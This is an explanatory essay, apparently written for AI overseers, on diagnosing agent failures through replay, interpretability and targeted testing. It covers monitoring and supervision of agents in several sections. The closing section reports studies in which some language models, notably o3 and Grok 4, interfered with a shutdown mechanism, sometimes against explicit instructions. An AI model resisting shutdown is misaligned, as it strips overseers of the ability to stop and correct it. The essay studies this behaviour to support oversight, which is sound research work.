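The placebo matters because language-model agents often behave differently on a second attempt. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), rerunning failed web tasks from the start without advice repaired 6.90% of them, while giving the system feedback from a critic repaired 3.73%. In one new run, the agent gave the accepted answer of 30% but wrote that it had relied on general historical patterns instead of the required evidence. Without a placebo, an overseer could easily credit a diagnosis for a success that was due to luck.

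Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each. They chose failures that the agents repeated on most fresh attempts and rarely recovered from when restarted. The best model, Grok 4.7, had a causal repair score of +51.3 points, and the weakest, Claude Haiku 5.5, had +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. Letting Claude Haiku 5.5 reason longer raised its score to +47.4, a bigger change than most gaps in the ranking. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

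Always naming the last step was a poor strategy here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last. But when models chose the last step freely, the repair worked 90% of the time, often because the agent had left out one final action.

Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they chose the step that most of the other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first by this measure but eighth by causal repair, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43. They conclude that agreeing about where a run went wrong is different from being able to repair it. They may be right, but the low correlation is weak evidence for this because the causal repair ranking is noisy. When they split the failures in half and ranked the models by causal repair on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of just 0.47. Noise could therefore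 explain much of the low correlation between causal repair and agreement with other models.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Four of the models also acted as supervisors, trying to prevent the same 62 failures as they happened. They monitored each run and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible, such as sending a refund. The researchers did not tell them whether a run would fail, and mixed in 25 successful runs to check for unnecessary interventions.

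Canale and Soulis found that GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair on the failing runs fell from +45.2 points as a diagnoser to +30.6 as a supervisor, a gap of 14.5 points when calculated from unrounded scores. As a supervisor, the model tended to intervene early and make the agent read something, such as an order, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later. The other three models showed no significant difference between the two roles. A clear gap in one of four models doesn't establish a general rule, but it does show that an overseer should not choose a live supervisor just because it explains past failures well.

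### Several repairs for one run

The 13 diagnosers disagreed most about a run in which the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The agent issued several refunds, e-mailed the customer at step 43 and finished at step 44. The checking program found only one fault, a missing or incomplete e-mail.

| Proposed change | Models | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
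|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different e-mail | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 or +80 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |

Replay rules out the proposed refund at step 42, because the agent did better with its original refund and succeeded three times out of five without help when it wrote the e-mail again. Replay does not distinguish between sending a better e-mail at step 43 and looking up an order at step 34, because both appear to work.

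Five continuations are also too few to be confident about a single run. If looking up the order at step 34 made no difference, three successes among the ten continuations would all be in the repaired group about one time in 12. By the same calculation, if the e-mail made no difference, a result of five against one would occur about one time in 42. A benchmark can average out this noise over 62 failures, but an overseer investigating one incident should run more continuations.

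If a replay succeeds often enough, it shows that a particular change at a particular step makes this agent more likely to complete this task, but not that the failure began at that step. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy could repair the run, and so could correcting the amount. They accept either correction because an operator mainly needs one that works, but they say a study of why agents fail would also need labels.

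A failed replay doesn't rule out a step as a cause either. If a run contains two independent mistakes, it will still fail if only one is corrected. Causal repair averaged +13.4 points across the models in the 13 runs where the checking program found at least three kinds of error, compared with +73.5 in the 12 runs whose only faults were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete e-mail. A replay can also fail because the replacement action was a bad correction for a step that was at fault. When Ma and colleagues tested suspected causes by editing an agent's instructions or plan and rerunning it, they could confirm or reject only 30% to 60% of them, depending on the tasks.

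Replay also requires that the overseer can restore the environment to its earlier state. This is usually possible for software in a test environment, but not when a real customer has received the wrong refund. ReplayRCA covers one simulated shop, and 41 of its 62 failures came from a single small model, so its scores may not carry over to other agents.

For the agent that skipped the policy, the two repairs suggest different permanent fixes. The company could make the agent read the policy before it starts, or have something check every refund before it goes out. Which fix would prevent more failures depends on how often the agent skips the policy and how often it miscalculates after reading it. Replaying this run cannot measure those rates, so the company would need to test the agent over many runs.

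## Whether looking inside the network leaves one explanation

Anyone with access to an agent's network can also look inside it for the cause of the agent's failures. Suppose the company's coding agent fails on long, many-file repairs because it loses track of code it has read. The network might contain components that store information about that code, and an engineer might see them fail during those repairs. That would favour the reading rule over the length rule.

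*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of a network's internal computations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers hope it will help them detect and control dangerous behaviour, but that it is not clear current methods can. Interpretability would help an overseer most if everyone who looked inside a network found the same mechanism.

### Identical behaviour, different networks

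Watching an agent may not reveal how it works. Gross and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same demonstrations to drive a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. A program then mapped everything each network could do. Starting from the opening state, it recorded the network's action, tracked every possible result and its probability, and repeated this for every state it reached. Comparing a sample of runs would not have proved that two networks behave alike, because new passengers appear at random and even identical taxis can have different runs. The maps were identical for 82 of the 100 networks, and all 82 always finished the five jobs.

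The researchers then ranked the inputs by how strongly a small change in each affected the network's output. Some networks ranked fuel second and others third. The differences were modest, since all 21 rankings that Gross and colleagues print have the same four inputs at the top. But when the researchers required five networks with identical behaviour to complete seven jobs instead of five, one always finished, one finished 94% of the time, one finished 18% of the time, and two never finished.

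The networks therefore differed in ways that could not show up in five-job runs. But Gross and colleagues did not show that the rankings could predict which networks would fail, so an overseer would need a better account of what each network was doing.

### Circuits, ablation and causal alignment

Researchers often begin by looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that can produce the behaviour without the rest. They treat the network as components joined by connections, or edges, and search for a small set of edges that gives the same outputs as the whole network. Then they try to find what each part of the circuit computes.

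*Ablation* means removing a component's activations, or overwriting them, to see whether the output changes. The result can depend on what replaces them. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they take on other capital questions also changed almost nothing. These neurons have nearly the same values for every question, so although the model seems to depend on them, there is no sign that they contain information about a particular city.

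In *causal alignment*, researchers start with a proposed algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate results. Suppose a network computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for this checks whether at least one input is 1, then whether both are, and gives 1 if only the first check succeeds. To test whether certain neurons hold the first check's result, researchers run the network on the inputs 0 and 0, but give those neurons the values they take when the inputs are 1 and 0. According to the algorithm, the output should change from 0 to 1. If the network matches the algorithm's prediction for every such swap, the alignment is perfect.

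### Many perfect explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether these tests leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, there were about 536 ways to interpret the neurons of one circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms by causal alignment. Both aligned perfectly with the network, in 159 different ways between them.

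XOR has only four input combinations, so a shortage of data does not explain the result. Some of the 85 circuits may be near-copies that differ by a connection with little effect, but that would not explain why two different algorithms aligned perfectly with the same network.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained more networks on simple logic functions, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

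It is hard to know what this implies for large language models. The number of explanations fell as a network learned more functions at once (up to four), perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations for each, but they are also far larger. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can count every circuit in a language model, so researchers have to compare the ones their methods find.

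### 15,840 ways to analyse GPT-2

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether analysts who make different but defensible choices would reach the same conclusion about GPT-2 small, a language model released in 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here Mary.

Mahale varied seven choices:

- how to score connections when searching for a circuit
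- how to ablate the connections left out
- what altered text to take replacement values from
- how to measure the circuit's performance
- how strict a threshold to use when choosing the circuit's size
- which version of the prompts to use
- which random sample of prompts to use

Every option came from published software. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Only 7,561 of these produced a circuit that met the threshold.

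A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement placed the behaviour mainly in the early, middle or late layers of the network and called the circuit sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on its size. The *flip rate* is the chance that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

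N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that give statement c. If six of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late ones, the flip rate is 53%.

For GPT-2, two analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. With nine possible statements, the rate would have been about 89% if all nine had been equally common. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges.

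Mahale proposes filing such an explanation only if one statement holds in at least 1 − α of the analyses, where α is the share of disagreement the reader will accept. Even at an α of 20%, the loosest value Mahale considered, the leading statement would have to hold in 80% of the analyses, about twice its actual share. The simplest version, with only two possible answers, held in 72.9% and also failed.

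Anyone applying this criterion must choose which analyses to include, but doesn't have to decide which one is right. Each analysis counts equally, so an analyst could raise the leading share by adding ten variants of a favoured method, much as near-copies of one rule can dominate a Rashomon set.

Mahale also recalculated the flip rate among analyses that had one thing in common:

| What the analyses had in common | Flip rate |
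|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Performance measure | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Circuit size accounts for most of the disagreement between the two most common statements. Of the 3,107 "early layers, distributed" statements, 2,692 came from very large circuits (at least 5,000 edges), while the "sparse" statements came from very small ones.

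Some disagreement remains after this correction. The 27.1% is an average that includes the largest circuits, which all gave the same statement. At each size up to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs gave different statements.

The circuits that the methods found still carry some information. Their flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of equal size. This comparison is most useful for small circuits, because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every component and always yields the same statement. At each size up to 200 edges, the circuits that the methods found were more consistent than random ones.

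The study has one author and covers one old model and one task. More than half of the surviving analyses used the same performance measure, because most of the circuits tested with the other three measures failed. Mahale has registered a repeat on another small model, Pythia-160m, but has not yet run it.

An overseer could get more agreement by accepting larger circuits, but would learn less from them. A 10,000-edge circuit contains almost a third of GPT-2 small's connections, so it hardly narrows down where the behaviour comes from. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Circuits made of whole components were consistent across inputs but nearly the same for unrelated tasks. Using single neurons instead made the circuits specific to a task, but they were then inconsistent across that task's inputs.

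### Whether different circuits are one mechanism

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing. If so, Mahale's analysts might be describing one mechanism in different ways.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found support for this idea in five Pythia language models. The models had to copy sequences of words, so after seeing A B C D and later A B C, a model should predict D. The researchers varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits. Circuits for words of different frequency shared between 37% and 76% of their edges on average, depending on the model. Circuits from repeated searches with words of the same frequency shared only slightly more, between 39% and 80%, so most of the variation came from the search rather than from separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

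They then tested what the differing edges did. Edges found only in the circuits for words of one frequency improved performance on other words 81% to 97% as much as on words of that frequency. In the four larger models, the edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests also detected real differences between circuits when the researchers trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue.

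Mahale argues that this can't explain the GPT-2 results, because the circuits there did not get the same examples right. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But a third of the 7,561 analyses produced circuits with only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. Circuits that are close to guessing would have a kappa near 0 whatever mechanism the model used. Kappa stayed below 0.05 for the larger circuits too, but the most accurate of these were right about 95% of the time, so they had few errors to compare. The low kappa shows that many defensible analyses fail to capture the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-2 contains rival mechanisms.

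Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, avoided this weakness by comparing circuits that perform well. They searched GPT-2 for circuits for the same name task, with a penalty for reusing edges already found. Circuit A had 1,158 edges and circuit B had 1,289. Both always scored the right name above the wrong one, yet they shared only 96 edges. Across 20 such searches, the circuits averaged above 99% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. The researchers conclude that a language model contains many competing mechanisms for one task.

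Their own results suggest that A and B are less separate than this. Deleting A from the full model left 1,193 of B's edges in place, but accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or B works only when the rest of the network is switched off. Either way, the intact network does not have two mechanisms that can each perform the task without the other.

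Chen and colleagues also found a set of three edges that could choose the right name 86.7% of the time. Deleting any one of them from the full model made almost no difference, but deleting any two cut accuracy to about 31%. When they barred all three from the search, they could find good circuits for each of the task's two sentence patterns separately, but not for the whole task. Whether the three edges are essential therefore depends on what counts as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that examples with the same task label may use different mechanisms, and that a circuit found on one variant of a task can work poorly on another.

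So the reply is partly right. Low overlap between two circuits is poor evidence that their mechanisms differ, and an overseer who receives both should test each on the other's inputs before treating them as competing explanations. But in the XOR network, the two algorithms describe different intermediate steps, and both pass the usual tests. Someone who only wants to predict the output can use either, but the choice matters if the algorithms lead to different repairs, as the length rule and the reading rule do.

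### Explanations as statistical estimates

Another reply is that disagreement is normal in science and researchers should measure it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against chance. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis did not correct for testing many places in the brain at once, it found "activity" related to the people's emotions.

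Interpretability methods can produce similar errors. The paper describes a language model with random weights. The model had learned nothing, but its activations could still be used to predict, better than chance, whether a film review was positive. A researcher can guard against this by repeating an analysis on randomized versions of the network. Twenty versions are enough to test a finding at the usual 5% level.

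This would catch some false explanations, but one comparison with chance is not enough. Yavuz's 12 neurons clearly outperformed random ones, even though they seemed to contain nothing about the city in question. That became apparent only when their values were replaced with those from other questions.

Stating the uncertainty helps only if it covers the choices that affect the result. In Mahale's study, using the same sample of prompts lowered the flip rate by 0.1 percentage points, so error bars based only on resampling the prompts would have missed nearly all of the disagreement. For the XOR network, more precise measurements would not help, because the rival explanations already fit perfectly.

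*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that better estimates of uncertainty cannot make an explanation identifiable. When several explanations fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them. This is practical for a tiny network, but GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections and far too many possible circuits to list. An overseer would have to sample them and could miss rival explanations, just as an analyst could when refitting a decision tree a few hundred times.

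As with failure models, assumptions or new evidence can reduce the number of rival explanations. The paper recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation when the researcher has only observed the network, and trying more varied interventions when several pathways can each produce the behaviour. Asking fewer questions about the network never rules out an explanation that already fits.

### Asking a narrower question

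A question about the effect of one specific change can have a single answer even when the full mechanism can't be identified. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what quantity they measure, which interventions they use, and which explanations fit their evidence equally well.

A second experiment by Yavuz showed the effect of changing certain neurons but left the mechanism unclear. Three small language models answered questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only for the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Changing 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

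Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons and found that the full group was rarely needed to change the answer, which means the experiment doesn't establish that the model works out its answer in those 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four to eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

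None of this undermines the narrower claim that changing these 12 neurons in this way changes this answer. The change reversed the model's preference for the right answer on the original question, but typically reduced that preference by only 9% to 18% on other questions. The experiment was also small, with at most 11 questions per model.

These language-model experiments all concern short answers, often a single word, rather than an agent that fails after dozens of steps. To use the same approach on the coding agent, engineers would first have to find the activations that store what the agent has read. Partway through a long repair, they could replace those activations with the ones from just after the agent read the relevant file. As a placebo, they could make an equally large change to unrelated activations in other attempts at the same repair. If the agent succeeded more often with the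 restored activations than with the placebo, forgetting what it had read would be a cause of failure on those repairs, whichever circuit was responsible. If it did not, the engineers might have chosen the wrong activations.

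## Tests that separate rival explanations

An overseer who can still run the agent can give it new tasks on which the rival explanations predict different results. More runs of the usual kind would add little, because the "long", "multi-file", "both" and "either" rules make the same prediction for 97% of the repairs in the 400-run record.

### Forty chosen runs

Suppose the overseer runs the agent on 20 new long single-file repairs and 20 new short multi-file repairs. In the record, 80% of the repairs that were both long and multi-file failed, as did about 10% of those that were neither. If the same rates apply wherever a rule predicts failure or success, the expected results are:

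| Rule | Failures in 20 long single-file repairs | Failures in 20 short multi-file repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 16 | 2 |
| Multi-file | 2 | 16 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Either | 16 | 16 |

Chance is unlikely to hide these differences in a test of 20 repairs. There is about a 99% probability that at least 12 will fail if the true failure rate is 80%, and about the same probability that at most five will fail if it is 10%.

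About ten failures in each group would be evidence against all four rules. If the true failure rate were 80%, a group would have ten or fewer failures only about once in 400 tests, and if it were 10%, a group would almost never have ten or more. There is already some sign of this result in the record, where three of the six repairs in each group failed. In that case, length and number of files might each add some risk, or the cause might be something nobody recorded, such as missing automated tests.

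The overseer could sometimes stop testing early. If the true failure rate is 80% rather than 10%, a long single-file repair is eight times as likely to fail, so each failure multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by eight, and each success divides them by 4.5. Three failures in a row turn even odds into 512 to 1. But this calculation assumes that one of the two rates is right. If the true rate were 50%, three failures in a row would still happen one time in eight, and an overseer who stopped there might never discover that all four rules were wrong.

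Adding a few ordinary repairs, on which all four rules agree, to the same batch would help reveal whether the developer has updated the agent since the overseer collected the record. If so, the rates of 80% and 10% may no longer hold.

### Choosing trials by committee

Anyone can see which repairs are in dispute when there are only two features, but with dozens of features and thousands of near-best trees, a program has to find the disputed repairs. *Query by committee*, a method from 1992, collects several models that fit the existing data and compares their predictions on cases whose outcomes are not yet known. It picks the case on which the models disagree most. Someone finds out the outcome, and the program refits the models and repeats the process. This is a form of *active learning*, in which a program chooses which cases people should label. For an overseer, labelling a case means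 running the agent on it.

A test can separate the rules only if they predict different results. If every rule gives a repair a 50% chance of failure, the outcome is uncertain but won't favour any rule. A repair that half the rules give an 80% chance of failure and the other half give 10% is a better choice, because its outcome will favour one half over the other.

Committees usually consist of models fitted to random parts of the data, which can miss most of the good explanations. Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *REALITrees*, used the whole Rashomon set of small decision trees instead. Their method, REAL, lists the set with a program by Arslan and colleagues, gives more weight to trees with better scores, and calculates the disagreement on each unlabelled case. With two possible outcomes, this is

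disagreement = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the weighted share of trees that predict failure. It is 0 when all the trees agree and 1 when they split evenly. With equal weights, the four rules have a disagreement of 1 on a long single-file repair and 0 on a long multi-file one. After each new label, REAL lists the Rashomon set again.

Nguyen and colleagues tested REAL on 20 public datasets, starting with 20 labelled cases in each. They measured how many labels it needed to reach 70%, 80% and 90% of the possible improvement in accuracy. The median was less than half the number needed with random choice. Committees of randomly varied trees also did well on some datasets, but on others they needed more than twice as many labels as random choice.

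REAL also worked well with moderately noisy labels. In simulated data with 25% of the labels reversed, it reached its best accuracy with nearly 100 fewer labels than the committees of randomly varied trees. With 45% reversed, no method had an advantage.

The method is weaker when the true relationship lies outside the class of models. In another simulation, the outcome depended on a weighted sum of 20 features, which small trees describe poorly. REAL did better than the other committees, but all of them did worse than choosing cases at random. An overseer can guard against this by picking some of the new tasks at random, since the committee may not help find the tasks where all its members are wrong.

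REAL is designed for accurate prediction, so an overseer who wants to find a cause may need to adjust it. Suppose the committee contains 97 versions of the "long" rule with slightly different cutoffs, plus one copy of each of the other three rules. On a clearly long single-file repair, 98 of the 100 rules predict failure, so the disagreement is only 0.14. On a repair of about 50 lines, the 97 versions may split almost evenly, which gives a disagreement near 1. The program would therefore use its first runs to find where "long" begins. Nguyen and colleagues intend the weights to reduce this problem, but near-copies fit about equally well and so get about equal weight. If the overseer grouped the rules by the features they use and gave each group one vote, the program would test the disputed cause first.

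### Training models to disagree

Nobody can list every good neural network, but researchers can deliberately train a few that differ from one another. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a program that learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The program could learn to recognize either the animal or the background. One labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would show which it had learned, but more photographs like the original ones would not.

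Their method, DivDis, needs labelled cases from the original source and unlabelled cases from the new setting. It has five steps:

1. Build a network with several outputs, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction.
2. Train every head to predict the labelled cases correctly.
3. At the same time, train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled cases.
4. Find the few unlabelled cases on which the heads' predictions differ most, and get labels for them.
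5. Keep the head that predicts those labels best.

The quantity that training minimizes is

Σᵢ errorᵢ + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ Dᵢ

I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is 0 when neither prediction helps to guess the other. Rewarding disagreement instead would not work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would be using the same features. Dᵢ measures how far a head's overall mix of answers is from the expected mix, and including it discourages the head from giving every case the same answer. The two λ values set how much each part counts.

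Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In the labelled photographs, every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land, while the new photographs included all four combinations. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination it handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, while two networks trained separately reached 34.8% together. Using new labels to choose between the two networks raised this to only 36.0%, probably because both had learned to rely on the background. With four labels, DivDis did better than two other methods that used 128.

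DivDis had mixed results when the misleading feature was less closely tied to the label. On a set of celebrity photographs, its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 55.0%. A competing method reached 81.1% when the researchers could use group labels to adjust it, but only 40.6% when they couldn't.

For the coding agent, the unlabelled cases could be descriptions of next month's repairs, which are easy to run through the heads. But if those repairs are also nearly all long and multi-file, there will be few cases where the heads can differ. DivDis also keeps the best head even if every head is poor. An overseer who sees about ten failures in each group of 20 should reject all the explanations instead of choosing the least bad one.

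### Automatic tests on prompts

Many rival explanations of a language model's behaviour concern something in its prompt, so a researcher can test them by editing the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated such tests with a system called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI model looks for unexpected behaviour in them and proposes explanations. The system then runs 5 to 15 experiments per behaviour, each time editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a model kept making the same coding error when asked for a random number. If misleading parameter names were the cause, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

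Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of these results to check whether tools that read a network's activations help explain behaviour. They asked an AI model to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It predicted no better with any of three such tools than from the transcript alone. The tools usually described both the prompt's feature and the behaviour, but almost never whether one caused the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, so the tools may do better on complicated ones. Still, an overseer who can rerun the model should run the edited prompt before relying on an interpretation of its activations.

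### Whether long runs make coding agents fail

Failed coding runs tend to be longer than successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found this for all 19 agents it studied, with failed runs 14% to 112% longer on average. One explanation is that agents lose their way in long runs, in which case a limit on steps might save money while losing few successful runs. Another is that hard tasks cause both long runs and failures. Comparing runs of the same task can help separate these explanations, because only the first predicts that the longer of those runs will fail more often.

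When the study made this comparison on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the relationship reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks. This does not show that longer runs help, because each task's runs came from different agents, and better agents may simply do more work. Agents that read more code before editing and did more testing tended to solve more tasks.

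To rule out that possibility, researchers need repeated runs of the same task by the same agent. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, analysed several collections of such runs. They illustrate the problem with two tasks that one agent attempted ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUC is 0.50, no better than guessing, because it gives all ten runs the same score.

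The same thing happened on a large scale. The table covers up to 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models:

| Information the predictor used | AUC over all runs | AUC within the same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| The task's failure rate for that model, without looking at the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
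| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The first few turns contain little information about whether a particular run will fail. Later turns contain more, although the 20-turn figure covers only runs that lasted that long. In 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUC within a task stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first 20 turns.

These early predictions don't test length directly, because all the runs in each row had reached the same number of turns. A third collection, with runs by 17 models, provides a more direct test. A predictor using measures of the whole run, including its number of turns, had an AUC of 0.587 among runs of the same task by the same model. This is little evidence that length has a separate effect. But the predictor was trained on many tasks at once, so it might have missed a pattern that appears only within tasks.

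In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) separate three possible reasons for failure: the task is hard, the model is weak, or the attempt went wrong. They examined runs by seven models on the same 500 tasks and trained predictors of the outcome on the first part of each run. These predictors had an AUC of about 0.62, compared with 0.92 for a difficulty score based on how often 16 other models failed the task. When the difficulty score was combined with the model's overall ability, adding a predictor made no measurable improvement.

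They also compared pairs of runs in which one model solved a task and another failed it. A predictor that detects trouble in a run should pick out the failure whichever model it came from. The predictors did so about 68% of the time when the generally weaker model had failed, but only about 42% of the time when the generally stronger model had. They had mostly learned to recognize weak models, even though their inputs didn't identify which model produced each run.

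Task difficulty explains only part of the variation in outcomes. Shi and Assunção also analysed repeated runs by two older models on 522 tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 53% of the variation, and differences between attempts by the same model at the same task accounted for 42%. Each cause of failure calls for a different response. A retry may fix a bad attempt, but a hard task may need a person and a weak model may need replacing.

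These results also limit what anyone can conclude from LeBet's test, which had one run per task. The monitor may have stopped runs on hard tasks without detecting anything wrong in those particular runs. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget, stopping early was worthwhile only if the monitor's AUC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

Even a strong link between length and failure within a task would not show that length causes failure, because an early mistake can make a run both longer and more likely to fail. To get better evidence, the overseer could let the agent work on each task for 40 steps and then, in a random half of the runs, replace its history with a short summary of its progress. If a long history causes failures, these runs should succeed more often than the rest.

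### Why some models interfere with shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism. The models were solving simple maths problems when they were told that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of the first 100 trials, and it sometimes interfered even when told to allow the shutdown.

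These models might have a tendency to preserve themselves. They might instead be trying to finish the maths problems, with no clear instruction about which order comes first. Google DeepMind's interpretability team favoured unclear priorities after studying Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setting. The team then changed the test in ways that should have different effects depending on the cause:

| Change | Expected if priorities were unclear | Expected from a strong self-preservation tendency |
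|---|---|---|
| State that shutdown comes before every other instruction | Compliance | Resistance |
| Also warn that the model will be wiped and replaced | Compliance | More resistance |
| Order the shutdown only after the maths is finished | Compliance | Resistance |

Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs of each version, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500. By contrast, Gemini had complied in 7% of runs when it had no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when it was told to allow shutdown. The team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or hand in answers early, so the 93% of runs that failed without an advance instruction were not all interference.

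The version with the shutdown after the maths is particularly informative because it removes the conflict without adding an emphatic order. The version with clearer priorities ranked the instructions. It also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes stopped and done nothing, apparently treating that as compliance. The rise from 84% to 100% could have come from either change.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reported Palisade's later results from more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Clearer and stronger instructions changed how often models interfered with shutdown, as the DeepMind team's explanation predicts. But some models still interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where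 developers put their own instructions, than when it was in the user's message. If unclear priorities were the whole explanation, models should have obeyed more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, at least if their developers train them to put it first.

The rates for individual models suggest that one explanation may not fit them all. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 interfered with shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. An instruction in the user's message reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still interfered in 67% of trials when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if the task was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put allowing shutdown above every other instruction. Unclear priorities explain the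 results for o3 and GPT-5 well but those for Grok 4 less well, and the DeepMind team did not test Grok 4.

A model that complies with clear orders may still have a slight tendency to avoid shutdown. If its tendency to follow instructions is much stronger, an emphatic order will hide the slight one. A model with no tendency to avoid shutdown would also comply, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations. More trials would not help much. Zero failures in 1,000 trials means the failure rate under that order is probably below 0.3%, but it doesn't show what the model would do without the order. The DeepMind team accepted that a mild preference was possible and concluded that the setting was too sensitive to wording to measure one.

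A better test for a weak tendency would use instructions that produce interference in about half of the trials, then vary only what the model stands to lose. In a similar test by Palisade, all the models interfered more often when told that they would never run again. The DeepMind team's warning about replacement had no such effect, but the team combined it with orders that already produced full compliance. Palisade's result is therefore some evidence for a survival-related tendency, although its researchers thought the models had probably recognized the situation as fictional.

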